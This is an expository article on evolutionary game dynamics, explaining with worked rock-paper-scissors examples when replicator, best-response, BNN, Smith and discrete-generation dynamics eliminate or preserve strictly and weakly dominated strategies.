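# Survival of dominated strategies and non-convergence under evolutionary dynamics

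## What are evolutionary dynamics, and why were they expected to produce rational play?

Evolutionary dynamics are mathematical rules for how the mix of behaviours in a large population changes over time, as behaviours that currently earn more replace those that earn less. Evolutionary biologists introduced them to study natural selection, though a few game theorists had anticipated the idea. Game theory usually predicts what well-informed and perfectly rational players would do. Economists adopted evolutionary dynamics because they seemed to offer a way to reach the same predictions without assuming that players know or reason much.

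The hope has only partly worked out. In some classes of games, play settles on the strategies rational players would choose, but in others it cycles or wanders without end. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2010) also proved, in *Survival of Dominated Strategies under Evolutionary Dynamics*, that under a wide range of dynamics there are games in which a strategy stays in use forever even though another available strategy always earns more.

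### Games with a large population

In a population game, a large number of people (or animals, or firms) each use one of n strategies, and a strategy's payoff depends on how many others use each strategy. *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics* (Sandholm, 2015) starts with the example of commuters choosing a route to work, where the delay on a route depends on how many other people drive it. Each driver has a negligible effect on the delays, and nobody needs to know who the other drivers are.

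The population state, x, is the list of shares x_1 ... x_n of the population using each strategy. An interior state gives every strategy a positive share. F_i(x) stands for the payoff to strategy i at state x, and the average payoff in the population is

F̄(x) = x_1 F_1(x) + ... + x_n F_n(x).

Take rock-paper-scissors, where a win pays 1, a loss costs 1 and a tie pays nothing, and suppose that agents meet at random. Rock then earns the share of Scissors minus the share of Paper, and the other two follow the same pattern. If half the population plays Rock, 30% Paper and 20% Scissors, the payoffs are:

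- Rock: 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1
- Paper: 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3
- Scissors: 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2

The average is 0.5 × (−0.1) + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × (−0.2) = 0, because one player's gain is always the other's equal loss.

A best response is a strategy with the highest payoff at the current state, here Paper. A Nash equilibrium is a population state at which every strategy in use earns the highest available payoff. The state above is not one, because 70% of the population could do better by switching to Paper. The only Nash equilibrium of this game has a third of the population on each strategy, where all three earn zero. Every population game with continuous payoffs has at least one Nash equilibrium, but the general proof relies on a fixed-point theorem and doesn't show how a population would reach one. Sandholm remarks that simply assuming equilibrium play is least convincing in the games where the proof requires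 the full power of the theorem.

A strictly dominated strategy earns less than some other strategy at every population state. The dominating strategy may be pure (a single entry on the list) or mixed (a fixed weighting of several entries, which earns the weighted average of their payoffs). In rock-paper-scissors, no pure or mixed strategy strictly dominates any of the three, because each is the only best response at some population state. If we add a fourth option, playing Scissors and paying a fee of 0.1 every time, the pure strategy Scissors strictly dominates it, and the domination margin d is 0.1. A dominated strategy need not be the worst one available. When nearly everyone plays Paper, Scissors earns almost 1 and the version with the fee almost 0.9, both far more than Rock or Paper.

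### From individual switching to an equation

To model how a population's behavior changes over time, Sandholm assumes that agents reconsider their strategies only occasionally and that, when they do, they respond to current conditions without forecasting future ones. A revision protocol specifies, for each pair of strategies i and j, the rate ρ_ij at which users of i switch to j. This rate may depend on the current payoffs and the current state.

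Over a short time dt, a share x_i ρ_ij dt of the population moves from i to j. Adding up all the arrivals at strategy i and subtracting all the departures gives

dx_i/dt = Σ_j x_j ρ_ji − x_i Σ_j ρ_ij.

The first sum is the inflow and the second the outflow. Every dynamic discussed below comes from putting some protocol into this equation.

Real populations are finite and their members revise their strategies at random moments, so the equation describes expected motion. A theorem that Kurtz published in 1970 justifies using it for large populations. Over any fixed, finite period, the probability that the random process stays within a given small margin of the equation's solution tends to 1 as the population grows. This guarantee does not extend to infinite time, so if a strategy survives forever under the equation, it is likely to survive for a long time in a large but finite population, but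 not necessarily forever.

### Copying people who earn more

Suppose an agent who reconsiders picks another member of the population at random, compares payoffs, and copies that person only if the other earns more, with a probability proportional to the difference. The chance of meeting a user of j is x_j, so the protocol is

ρ_ij = x_j · max(0, F_j − F_i).

Put this into the equation. The inflow to i from j is x_j x_i max(0, F_i − F_j), and the outflow from i to j is x_i x_j max(0, F_j − F_i). At most one of the two is positive, and their difference is simply x_i x_j (F_i − F_j). Summing over j gives

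dx_i/dt = x_i (F_i(x) − F̄(x)).

This is the replicator dynamic, in which each strategy's share grows at a percentage rate equal to its payoff minus the population average. In the rock-paper-scissors state above, Rock users switch to Paper at rate 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 and Scissors users at rate 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Weighted by their shares (0.5 and 0.2), these rates give an inflow of 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.09, which equals Paper's share of 0.3 times its advantage of 0.3 over the average.

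Taylor and Jonker introduced the equation in 1978 as a model of natural selection, with genetic types in place of strategies. Economists later reinterpreted it as a model of copying. Different copying rules lead to the same equation: agents can look only at the payoff of the person they meet, or only at their own, provided the copying rates change linearly with that payoff.

### Three dynamics without copying

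Three other dynamics appear throughout the literature, and all of them let agents pick a strategy directly from the list.

Under the best response dynamic, which Gilboa and Matsui proposed in 1991, an agent who reconsiders switches to whichever strategy currently has the highest payoff. The agent must know exactly which strategy that is, and a tiny change in payoffs can reverse the choice.

Under the Brown-von Neumann-Nash (BNN) dynamic, an agent considers a randomly chosen strategy and may adopt it if it pays more than the population average, so the agent must know that average. The agent's own payoff doesn't affect the decision, so an agent who is doing very well may switch to a strategy that is only slightly above average. Brown and von Neumann devised the dynamic in 1950 for zero-sum games. Nash then used a version of it in a proof that equilibria exist, and game theorists forgot about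 it for some forty years.

Under the Smith dynamic, an agent also tries a strategy at random but compares its payoff with that of the current one, so the agent needs to know only two payoffs. Hofbauer and Sandholm therefore consider this rule more realistic than the BNN rule.

The table gives each dynamic's protocol and the direction in which it moves the example state, as rates of change for Rock, Paper and Scissors in that order. The time units are arbitrary, so only the proportions within a row are meaningful.

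| Dynamic | Switching rate from i to j | Rate of change of x_i | Motion at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | x_j · max(0, F_j − F_i) | x_i (F_i − F̄) | −0.05, +0.09, −0.04 |
| Best response | 1 if j is the best response, otherwise 0 | 1 − x_i if i is the best response, otherwise −x_i | −0.50, +0.70, −0.20 |
| BNN | max(0, F_j − F̄) | max(0, F_i − F̄) − x_i Σ_j max(0, F_j − F̄) | −0.15, +0.21, −0.06 |
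| Smith | max(0, F_j − F_i) | Σ_j x_j max(0, F_i − F_j) − x_i Σ_j max(0, F_j − F_i) | −0.18, +0.30, −0.12 |

All four dynamics raise the share of Paper and lower the shares of the other two strategies. The best response and BNN dynamics move the population in the same direction here because only Paper has an above-average payoff. When two strategies have above-average payoffs, these dynamics generally move the population in different directions. The replicator and Smith dynamics each split the losses between Rock and Scissors differently, and such differences add up over time. In this game, the replicator dynamic moves the population around the equilibrium in closed loops, while the other three bring it to the equilibrium from any starting point.

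The dynamics differ more deeply in whether agents copy one another. Under the replicator dynamic, which is imitative, agents copy strategies already in use, so an unused strategy stays unused. The other three dynamics are innovative, meaning that an unused strategy can appear if its payoff is high enough. Suppose everyone plays Rock and earns 0, while Paper would earn 1. Under the replicator dynamic nothing changes, because there is no Paper player to copy. Under the other three, agents begin switching to Paper at once. In *Survival of Dominated Strategies under Imitation Dynamics*, Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022) organize their account of which strategies survive around this division, but argue that it matters less than economists had believed.

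### Behaving as if rational

In economics, the idea that selection can stand in for reasoning is as old as the work of Brown and von Neumann and older than the other work discussed here. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that firms facing real uncertainty cannot maximise profit in any meaningful sense, but that economists can still predict their behaviour because profitable firms survive and loss-making ones disappear, however their managers reasoned.

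Alchian illustrates the idea with travellers who leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict that before long only the travellers on it will still be going, although none of them had a reason for choosing it. If the petrol stations move to another road, the pattern of travel changes too, even though no traveller changes course.

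Alchian drew a limited conclusion from this, writing that "realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success". A firm has to do better than its actual competitors, which may all be doing badly. Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that natural selection helps to validate the hypothesis that firms maximise profit, since the hypothesis sums up the conditions for survival (quoted in Blume and Easley, 2007, *Market Competition and Selection*). Enke had taken a similar position two years earlier, at least for competitive industries. He thought that only firms that come near the optimum by luck or skill will last in these industries, and that economists may treat every firm as if it knew how to get there.

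Koopmans objected in 1957 that anyone who relies on such a process ought to model it. Later economists did, and the results that Blume and Easley survey are mixed. In a model by Nelson and Winter, prices are fixed and all firms have access to the same technology, so one kind of firm is always the fittest and grows fastest, and the argument works. Dutta and Radner allowed profits to be random and found that firms which maximise expected profit are not the most likely to survive. Their owners take out so much in dividends that a long enough run of losses bankrupts the firm. Once prices respond to which firms hold the capital, the ranking of firms by profit can shift as the mix of firms changes. Blume and Easley had shown in earlier work that the process may then never settle down and that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

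That last complication is the normal condition in a population game, where every payoff depends on the population state. Evolutionary game theory therefore gives the as-if argument a fairly demanding test. Applied to population games, the argument makes two separate claims:

- Strictly dominated strategies disappear.
- Play reaches a Nash equilibrium.

The claim that a population reaches Nash equilibrium is much stronger than the claim that it drops strictly dominated strategies. Nobody uses a strictly dominated strategy at a Nash equilibrium, because another strategy has a higher payoff, so a population that reaches equilibrium has also dropped its dominated strategies. But a population can satisfy the weaker claim without reaching equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, no strategy is dominated, so a population can cycle indefinitely without contradicting that claim.

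Nash had something like the equilibrium claim in mind when he wrote his thesis. An unpublished section sketched a "mass action" interpretation of equilibrium, with large populations in place of two calculating players. The claim about domination is weaker. Hofbauer and Sandholm call the avoidance of strategies that another pure strategy strictly dominates the mildest requirement in standard game theory. Players can meet it without predicting what others will do, because the dominating strategy is better whatever they do. If simple agents cannot be relied on to meet even this requirement, the as-if argument is doubtful even before we consider whether they reach equilibrium.

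### Where play can settle

Part of the equilibrium claim does hold. If the population starts at an interior state and its path converges, the limit is a Nash equilibrium under each of the four dynamics, though the reasons differ slightly.

The rest points of the BNN and Smith dynamics are exactly the Nash equilibria. At any other state, some agents have a better option that their rule allows them to find, and Sandholm reports that enough of them switch to it to keep the population moving. Since a path can converge only to a rest point, any path that converges must converge to a Nash equilibrium.

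Under the best response dynamic, if a strategy in use at z were not a best response there, it would not be a best response anywhere near z either, because payoffs are continuous. Agents would keep leaving it and none would join, so its share would decay towards zero, which contradicts its being in use at z.

The replicator dynamic needs more care because it has rest points that are not equilibria, such as the state where everyone plays Rock. Suppose a path from the interior converged to such a rest point, z. All strategies in use at z earn the average payoff there. Since z is not an equilibrium, some unused strategy j would earn more than the average by some amount c > 0. Once the path is close enough to z, j beats the average by at least c/2, so its share grows at least as fast as e^(ct/2). This contradicts convergence to z, where j's share is zero. The argument requires j to start with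 a positive share, which is why the result is about interior paths. Near the all-Rock state, for example, Paper's advantage is close to 1. If one agent in a thousand plays Paper and hardly anyone plays Scissors, Paper reaches half the population after about seven units of time.

Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, list this result as part of the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory. Another part is that every stable rest point of the replicator dynamic, meaning one that nearby paths stay near, is a Nash equilibrium. Daniel Friedman (1991), in *Evolutionary Games in Economics*, extended that part to large classes of dynamics under which fitter strategies gain on less fit ones. These theorems restrict where a path can end up if it converges, but none of them guarantees that it does.

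If play converges under these dynamics, it converges to a Nash equilibrium, and the share of any strictly dominated strategy goes to zero, whether the dominating strategy is pure or mixed. A strictly dominated strategy can therefore survive only if play keeps moving. Hofbauer and Sandholm explain that when play settles, payoffs settle too, so even a crude rule will eventually sort the best strategies from the rest. While payoffs are still changing, however, a rule that favours strategies with high current payoffs may keep sending agents to one that is often good but never best, such as Scissors with a fee in a population that keeps returning to Paper.

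Dominated strategies can survive here only if play never settles down, but constant change does not guarantee their survival. The replicator dynamic eliminates every pure strategy that another pure strategy strictly dominates, even when play among the remaining strategies keeps cycling.

The argument does not apply to some protocols, because they come to rest at states that are not Nash equilibria. If agents choose with a small random error, as in the logit dynamic, every strategy, including dominated ones, still has a positive share when the population comes to rest. Mertikopoulos and Viossat also describe copying rules under which agents keep switching even when all strategies have equal payoffs. Under these rules, a dominated strategy can survive in a population whose strategy shares have stopped changing.

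## When does selection eliminate a strictly dominated strategy?

Under the replicator dynamic, every strictly dominated strategy dies out if the population starts at an interior state. The result goes back to Akin's *Domination or Equilibrium* (1980), and the proof takes only a few lines.

### The ratio argument

Suppose that pure strategy j strictly dominates pure strategy i. Under the replicator dynamic, their shares grow at the percentage rates F_j − F̄ and F_i − F̄. The growth rate of a ratio is the difference between the growth rates of its two parts, so the population average cancels:

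d/dt ln(x_i / x_j) = (F_i − F̄) − (F_j − F̄) = F_i − F_j.

The ratio of the dominated share to the dominating share therefore shrinks at a rate equal to the payoff gap. If the gap is never smaller than d, then

x_i(t) / x_j(t) ≤ [x_i(0) / x_j(0)] · e^(−dt).

The right-hand side goes to zero and x_j cannot exceed 1, so x_i also goes to zero. A positive d exists even if the gap varies from state to state, because payoffs are continuous and the set of population states is closed and bounded. The gap therefore has a smallest value, which is positive because of strict domination.

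If equal numbers play Scissors and a version of Scissors with a fee of 0.1 at the start, the ratio of the fee version to Scissors after t units of time is e^(−0.1t). The ratio reaches 1 to 100 when t = ln(100)/0.1, or about 46, and 1 to 10,000 after about 92. Halving the fee to 0.05 doubles both times.

The dominated strategy can still spread for a while. If 85% of the population plays Paper and the other three strategies have 5% each, Scissors earns 0.8 and the version with the fee earns 0.7, while the population average is −0.005. Their shares grow at proportional rates of 0.805 and 0.705, so the dominated strategy's share falls relative to that of Scissors at a proportional rate of 0.1. That rate stays the same whatever the population's mix of strategies, so the dominated strategy dies out even if the population cycles forever.

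The continuous-time replicator dynamic eliminates every strictly dominated strategy when it starts from an interior state. People sometimes cite the dynamic as one that lets such strategies survive, probably because Dekel and Scotchmer's *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior* (1992) contains an example of survival. That example uses a discrete-time version of the dynamic. Dekel and Scotchmer point this out themselves, and they credit Samuelson and Zhang with showing that strictly dominated strategies go extinct in continuous time.

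The proof needs one change when only a mixed strategy dominates. Suppose that players of rock-paper-scissors can also sit out, which always earns −0.1, and that any gesture earns 0 against someone sitting out. None of the three gestures dominates sitting out, because each can earn close to −1, but an equal mix of the three earns exactly 0 at every state. The proof then uses the geometric mean of the three shares, (x_R x_P x_S)^(1/3), in place of x_j. Its growth rate is the average of the three growth rates, so the share of people sitting out shrinks relative to it at a rate of 0.1. Since the geometric mean is never more than a third, the share sitting out goes to zero.

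### Other copying rules

The ratio argument works for any dynamic of the form dx_i/dt = x_i g_i(x) in which the strategy with the higher payoff always has the higher growth rate g, even if growth rates don't equal payoffs. These dynamics are called monotone. If j strictly dominates i, then g_j − g_i is positive at every state and, by the same reasoning as before, has a positive minimum, so the ratio x_i/x_j shrinks at least that fast. Nachbar proved in 1990 that monotone dynamics eliminate any pure strategy that is strictly dominated by another pure strategy, and Samuelson and Zhang extended the result in 1992.

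Elimination can be slow even when it is guaranteed. Suppose growth depends on the cube of the payoff. The growth rate of a strategy that earns 0.1 is then only 0.001 higher than that of one that earns 0. If payoffs stayed at those values and the two strategies started out equally common, the worse one would take about 4,600 units of time to become 100 times rarer than the better one.

Mertikopoulos and Viossat point out that the monotone dynamics are exactly those that arise from the standard models of copying one randomly met person, provided that the net rate of switching towards a strategy is higher the more it pays. Monotonicity is sufficient for elimination but not necessary. *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics* (2019) describes a copying rule that depends only on the order of payoffs. The resulting dynamic is not monotone, but it also eliminates strategies strictly dominated by a pure strategy.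 A strategy dominated only by a mixed strategy may survive.

### Always switching to the best response

The best response dynamic eliminates strictly dominated strategies for a much simpler reason. If a pure or mixed strategy dominates i, then at every state some pure strategy earns more than i, so i is never a best response. Nobody switches to it, and its users leave at a constant rate:

x_i(t) = x_i(0) · e^(−t).

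After 4.6 units of time, only 1% of the original users are left. Agents abandon a strategy that lowers their payoff by 0.001 as quickly as one that lowers it by 10, so Hofbauer and Sandholm describe the elimination as true by construction.

### Which kind of domination each class removes

A monotone dynamic orders the growth rates of pure strategies correctly, but that isn't enough to deal with mixtures. Suppose that two strategies take turns earning 1 and 3, while a third always earns 1.9. An even mix of the first two always earns 2, so it strictly dominates the steady strategy. Now let growth depend on payoff through an increasing function f:

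- If f squares the payoff, the mix has an average growth rate of (1 + 9)/2 = 5, against 3.61 for the steady strategy.
- If f takes the square root, the mix averages 1.366 and the steady strategy 1.378, so the dominated strategy pulls ahead.

Squaring favors variable payoffs because it is convex, while the square root favors steady ones because it is concave. Viossat (2015), in *Evolutionary dynamics and dominated strategies*, compares this to attitudes to risk: a person with a convex utility function prefers a gamble to receiving its average payoff for certain.

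Viossat's *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies* (2018) uses this idea to sort the known results into four classes. Here, the growth rate of a mixed strategy is the weighted average of the growth rates of its components, and pure strategies count as mixed. Hofbauer and Weibull's *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies* (1996) proves the elimination theorem for convex monotone dynamics and shows that convexity is essentially necessary. The result for concave monotone dynamics appears to be Viossat's own.

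| Class | When a higher payoff guarantees faster growth | Shape of f | What it eliminates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone | A pure strategy earns more than a pure one | Increasing | Pure strategies that a pure strategy strictly dominates |
| Convex monotone | A mixed strategy earns more than a pure one | Increasing and convex | Pure strategies that any strategy strictly dominates |
| Concave monotone | A pure strategy earns more than a mixed one | Increasing and concave | Pure and mixed strategies that a pure strategy strictly dominates |
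| Aggregate monotone | Any strategy earns more than any other | Increasing and linear | All strictly dominated strategies |

The replicator dynamic is aggregate monotone. Samuelson and Zhang showed that, in a single population playing a two-player game, every other aggregate monotone dynamic follows the same paths and differs only in how fast it moves along them.

Agents use pure strategies, so a mixed strategy has no share of its own. Viossat counts a mixture as eliminated when the smallest share among its components goes to zero. Consider a game with strategies A, B and C in which A and B each earn 3 against themselves and 0 otherwise, while C earns 2 against A or B and 1 against itself. C strictly dominates the even mix of A and B, by at least 0.5. Under the replicator dynamic, the product of A's and B's shares goes to zero, so the two cannot both remain common. In this game, one of them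 disappears for good. *Recurrence of the Unfit* (Akin and Hofbauer, 1982) shows that in other games the components of a dominated mixture may become rare at different times, so none of them has to vanish.

### Several rounds of elimination

Once a strategy has gone, others may become dominated in the game that remains. Suppose that agents meet at random and earn the following payoffs:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
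|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2 |

B earns 1 more than C against every opponent, so it strictly dominates C. A does not dominate B, because B earns far more than A against C. Once C is deleted, A always earns 1 more than B, so B is deleted too and only A remains.

The replicator dynamic makes the same deletions, but they overlap in time. Suppose A and B start with 10% each and C with 80%. At first B earns 2.2 more than A and grows quickly relative to it. The ratio of C to B falls exponentially from 8 at a rate of 1, so it reaches one eighth after about 4.2 units of time, and C's share is at most one eighth from then on. The payoff advantage of A over B, 1 − 4x_C, is then at least 0.5. By the same argument, the ratio of B to A now falls at a rate of at least 0.5, and the population converges to A.

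The general proof repeats this step. Once the strategies deleted in earlier rounds are rare enough, they can no longer reverse the payoff gap that matters in the next round. Viossat gives the result for all four classes, each with the kind of domination listed for it above, and it also holds for pure strategies under the best response dynamic. When only one strategy is left at the end, as in this game, eliminating dominated strategies is enough to bring the population to the Nash equilibrium, so both of the as-if claims hold.

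### Why the starting point matters

In rock-paper-scissors with the fee, if nobody plays plain Scissors at the start, copying can't introduce it. The replicator dynamic then works on a game with three strategies: Rock, Paper and Scissors with the fee. None of these strictly dominates another. The population moves in closed loops around a rest point where a third of it pays the fee, and nobody ever switches to plain Scissors, which would avoid the fee.

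A tiny share of plain Scissors players is enough to change this. If one agent in a million starts with plain Scissors and a third of the population pays the fee, fee payers initially outnumber plain Scissors players by about 333,000 to 1. This ratio falls exponentially at a rate of 0.1, reaching 1 to 1 after about 127 units of time and 1 to 100 about 46 units later. The best response dynamic is innovative, so it doesn't need anyone to start with plain Scissors.

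### Weak domination

A weakly dominated strategy never earns more than the strategy that dominates it, and it earns less at some states but not all. The gap can therefore be zero, so the ratio argument no longer has a positive d. Suppose A always earns 1, B earns 1 against A or B but 0 against C, and C always earns 0. Then A weakly dominates B, and its advantage equals C's share, x_C. But A strictly dominates C, so C dies out exponentially and A's advantage over B shrinks to zero. If the three start with equal shares, x_C is at most e^(−t), so A's total advantage over B, accumulated over all time, is at most 1. The ratio of A to B therefore never exceeds e, or about 2.7, and B always keeps more than a quarter of the population.

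This matters for anyone who designs rules assuming that people avoid weakly dominated strategies. Cabrales and Ponti (1996), in *Implementation, Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies and Evolutionary Dynamics*, studied a scheme by Sjöström in which agents report their own preferences and those of their neighbours. Lying about oneself is weakly dominated, but it lowers the liar's payoff only when the other reports contradict one another completely. Agents who cause such contradictions do badly, so they learn to avoid them, and the pressure to be truthful may fade before the lies disappear. Cabrales and Ponti found that under monotone dynamics, play can converge to many equilibria other than the truthful one, including some with much lower payoffs.

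A weakly dominated strategy disappears if the population keeps returning to states where it earns less than the strategy that dominates it. In *Evolutionary dynamics and dominated strategies*, Viossat mentions a French children's version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth option, Well, which beats Rock and Scissors and loses to Paper. Well weakly dominates Rock, and its advantage equals the combined share of Rock and Well. The advantage therefore can't vanish while Rock remains common, so the replicator dynamic eliminates Rock. Viossat reports that children still play Rock a lot, and that university students often fail to notice that it is a bad choice. He takes this as a hint that real learning may resemble dynamics that let people try strategies directly more than it resembles the replicator dynamic.

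Memory of past payoffs also helps eliminate dominated strategies. Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2012), in *Higher Order Game Dynamics*, analyse a version of the replicator dynamic in which agents respond to a strategy's accumulated payoff instead of its current one. The payoff gap then sets the acceleration of the log ratio of the strategies' shares rather than its speed. With a constant gap of 0.1 and no initial bias, equal shares become 1 to 100 after about 9.6 units of time, compared with 46 under the ordinary replicator dynamic. Weakly dominated strategies also disappear, because the dominating strategy's early advantage stays in its accumulated payoff after the difference in current payoffs has disappeared. Strategies that become weakly dominated only after a round of deletion can still survive. For monotone copying without this kind of memory, Bernergård and Mohlin (2019), in *Evolutionary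 Selection against Iteratively Weakly Dominated Strategies*, give conditions under which selection eliminates strategies even through several rounds of weak domination, and apply them to price competition between two firms and to first-price auctions.

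## When can selection keep a strategy that only a mixture dominates?

No agent in these models plays a mixture, so a mixed strategy cannot spread and displace the strategy it dominates. The pure strategies in the mixture have to displace it separately. If their payoffs fluctuate, whether the dominated strategy survives depends on how good and bad periods combine to determine overall growth.

Suppose strategies T and B alternate between earning 1 and 9, with one earning 9 whenever the other earns 1, while M always earns 4.5. An even mix of T and B always earns 5, so it strictly dominates M by a margin d of 0.5. Viossat uses a game like this, in which opponents alternate between two actions, to show how the growth rule matters. The table gives each strategy's growth over two periods, one good and one bad for T, leaving out the population average.

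| Growth rule | T or B | M | Ratio of M to T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous time, growth rate equal to payoff | e^(1+9) = e^10 | e^(4.5+4.5) = e^9 | Falls by a factor of 2.7 |
| Continuous time, growth rate equal to the square root of payoff | e^(1+3) = e^4 | e^(2.12+2.12) = e^4.24 | Rises by a factor of 1.27 |
| Separate generations, offspring equal to payoff | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25 | Rises by a factor of 2.25 |

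The replicator dynamic eliminates M, while the concave square root again favours the steady strategy. When generations are separate, growth multiplies from one to the next, so a strategy's long-run growth depends on the geometric mean of its payoffs, which is 3 for T and 4.5 for M. After twelve generations, the ratio of M to T is about 130 times its starting value.

The opponents' alternation is assumed here. In a population game, payoffs vary only if the population state does, so the population itself has to generate the fluctuations. Dekel and Scotchmer, and later Hofbauer and Weibull, achieved this by adding a fourth strategy to rock-paper-scissors.

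### A safe option in rock-paper-scissors

When a strategy's growth rate is an increasing function f of its current payoff, selection eliminates strictly dominated strategies if f is convex. Hofbauer and Weibull showed that if f is not convex, there are games in which a strictly dominated pure strategy survives from a large set of interior starting points. This is true even if f fails to be convex only over a narrow range, because one can choose a game whose payoffs fall within that range.

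Their game adds a fourth strategy, Safe, to rock-paper-scissors. The payoffs given here are only illustrative. Among the three gestures, a win is worth 9, a tie 4.5 and a loss 1. Safe earns 4.6 against any gesture and 0 against itself, and each gesture earns 1 against Safe. An even mix of the gestures earns about 4.83 against any gesture and 1 against Safe, so it strictly dominates Safe by at least 0.23.

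If almost everyone plays Rock, Safe earns slightly more than Rock and spreads until it reaches one eleventh of the population, where both earn 4.18. Paper is rare but earns 8.27, so it eventually replaces Rock. Safe settles at one eleventh again alongside Paper, until Scissors replaces Paper, and later Rock replaces Scissors. The population can therefore cycle through three mixtures, each with about 9% Safe.

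Safe's survival depends on whether the population moves towards this loop or away from it. At the Rock stop, Paper is growing and Scissors, which earns 1, is shrinking:

- Under the replicator dynamic, Paper gains on Rock at a rate of 8.27 − 4.18 = 4.09, while Scissors loses ground at a rate of 3.18. Rare gestures recover faster than they decline, so the population leaves the loop and spirals in to equal shares of the three gestures. Safe dies out.
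- If f is the square root, Paper gains at a rate of 2.88 − 2.04 = 0.83 and Scissors loses at 1.04. Rare gestures now decline faster than they recover. The population gets closer to the loop on every circuit, and its stops become longer and longer. Safe never dies out.

Even with the square root, Safe dies out if the population starts with little Safe and close enough to equal shares of the gestures. Payoffs then differ so little that f is almost a straight line over their range, and the population behaves as it would under the replicator dynamic.

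### Growth in separate generations

Dekel and Scotchmer kept growth proportional to payoff but replaced continuous time with generations. In *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior*, payoffs are numbers of offspring, and a strategy's share in the next generation is its current share multiplied by F_i/F̄. The payoffs in their first example, with gestures in place of their letters A, B and C, are:

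| | Against Rock | Against Paper | Against Scissors | Against D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1 | 0 | 2.35 | 0.1 |
| Paper | 2.35 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Scissors | 0 | 2.35 | 1 | 0.1 |
| D | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 |

The payoff for a win, W, has to lie in a narrow range. An even mix of the gestures earns (1 + W)/3 against any gesture, which is more than D's 1.1 only if W is greater than 2.3. At W = 2.35, the mix earns 1.117. Against D, the mix earns 0.1 and D earns 0, so the mix strictly dominates D. At every state, some gesture earns at least as much as the mix, so D is never a best reply.

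The upper limit makes D better than average when one of the gestures is missing. If two gestures are in use with shares p and 1 − p, and D is very rare, the average payoff is

F̄ = 1 + (W − 2) · p(1 − p).

This is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1 + (W − 2)/4. It stays below 1.1 if W is less than 2.4, and at W = 2.35 its maximum is 1.0875. Dekel and Scotchmer say that the upper limit only simplifies their proof and that D also survives at exactly 2.4.

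D therefore earns less than the average when the three gestures are about equally common, and more when one is nearly absent. The best reply in that case earns even more, but it is too rare to raise the average much.

The population keeps reaching states where a gesture is rare, because each generation is a jump that overshoots the curve a continuous process would follow. Near equal shares, the distance from the centre grows by about 13% per generation. In a population with 50% Rock, 30% Paper, 20% Scissors and a trace of D, the average payoff is 1.109, so D is shrinking slightly. Six generations later, the shares are about 10%, 29% and 61%, and the average has fallen to 1.093, so D is growing. Close to a state where everyone plays the same gesture, the average is about 1 and D grows by 10% per generation. If the other gestures remained absent, D would keep growing until it made up half the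 population.

Dekel and Scotchmer use this in a proof by contradiction. If D's share tended to zero, the population would repeatedly approach the edge of the three-gesture game, where D grows. The only exception is a path that converges to equal shares of Rock, Paper and Scissors, and a path does that only if the three shares are equal from the start. D therefore dies out only from such a start.

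A dominated strategy can survive this way only if no pure strategy strictly dominates it. If a pure strategy j strictly dominates i, each generation multiplies the ratio x_i/x_j by F_i/F_j. With positive payoffs, that factor stays below 1 by at least a fixed amount, so i dies out in discrete time as well.

### The same payoffs in continuous time

Under the continuous-time replicator dynamic, the mix's advantage of at least one sixtieth is enough to eliminate D, and the population spirals in to equal shares of the gestures.

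When generations are separate, the logarithms of the payoffs add up over time. When everyone plays Rock, the growth factors of Rock, Paper and Scissors are 1, 2.35 and 0. Their arithmetic mean is 1.117, but their geometric mean is zero. Even with 50% Rock, 30% Paper and 20% Scissors, the geometric mean is 1.09, less than D's 1.1.

Cabrales and Sobel reconciled the two results in 1992. Viossat presents their idea with a constant C, the background fitness, which is the number of offspring everyone has regardless of the game:

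x_i(next) = x_i · (C + F_i) / (C + F̄).

With a larger C, the shares change less each generation, so the process is closer to continuous time. In the game with T, B and M, T now grows by a factor of (C + 1)(C + 9) over two generations and M by (C + 4.5)². If C is greater than 11.25, T grows more than M and M dies out. Dekel and Scotchmer's game has a C of zero. Raising it to 27 is enough to eliminate D from every interior starting state, but the game then accounts for only about 4% of reproduction.

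For any given game, a large enough C eliminates all strictly dominated strategies, but no constant C works for every game. If M earned 4.99 instead of 4.5, C would have to exceed 795. Viossat shows that a background fitness C that grows without limit works for every game, provided it grows slowly enough that the sum of 1/C over all generations is infinite. Setting C equal to the generation number meets this condition, but setting it to the square of that number slows the process so much that it effectively stops before selection has finished.

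Discrete time alone does not let a dominated strategy survive. If the number of offspring is an exponential function of payoff, the logarithm of growth is the payoff, so the continuous-time argument holds for steps of any size. In *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, Falniowski and Mertikopoulos compare this update rule with two others and find that rules with the same continuous-time limit can behave very differently, some of them chaotically.

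### Inheriting more than a pure strategy

So far, each agent has inherited one pure strategy. Suppose instead that some agents inherit a mixed strategy and play each gesture a third of the time. In Dekel and Scotchmer's game, these mixers average at least 1.117 offspring each, whatever the rest of the population does, while D players average 1.1. The ratio of D players to mixers therefore falls by at least 1.5% per generation and reaches a hundredth of its initial value within about 306 generations. Cycling no longer protects D, because the mixers average over good and bad payoffs within each generation.

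Dekel and Scotchmer proved, for games in general, that if the initial population contains agents close to every possible mixed strategy, the frequency with which agents play any strictly dominated strategy tends to zero. Selection acts even against agents who play it only occasionally, because an agent who replaced it with the dominating mixture would always do better. The same argument applies to strategies eliminated by repeated deletion of dominated strategies. It also holds approximately for a large enough finite population whose members draw their mixed strategies at random.

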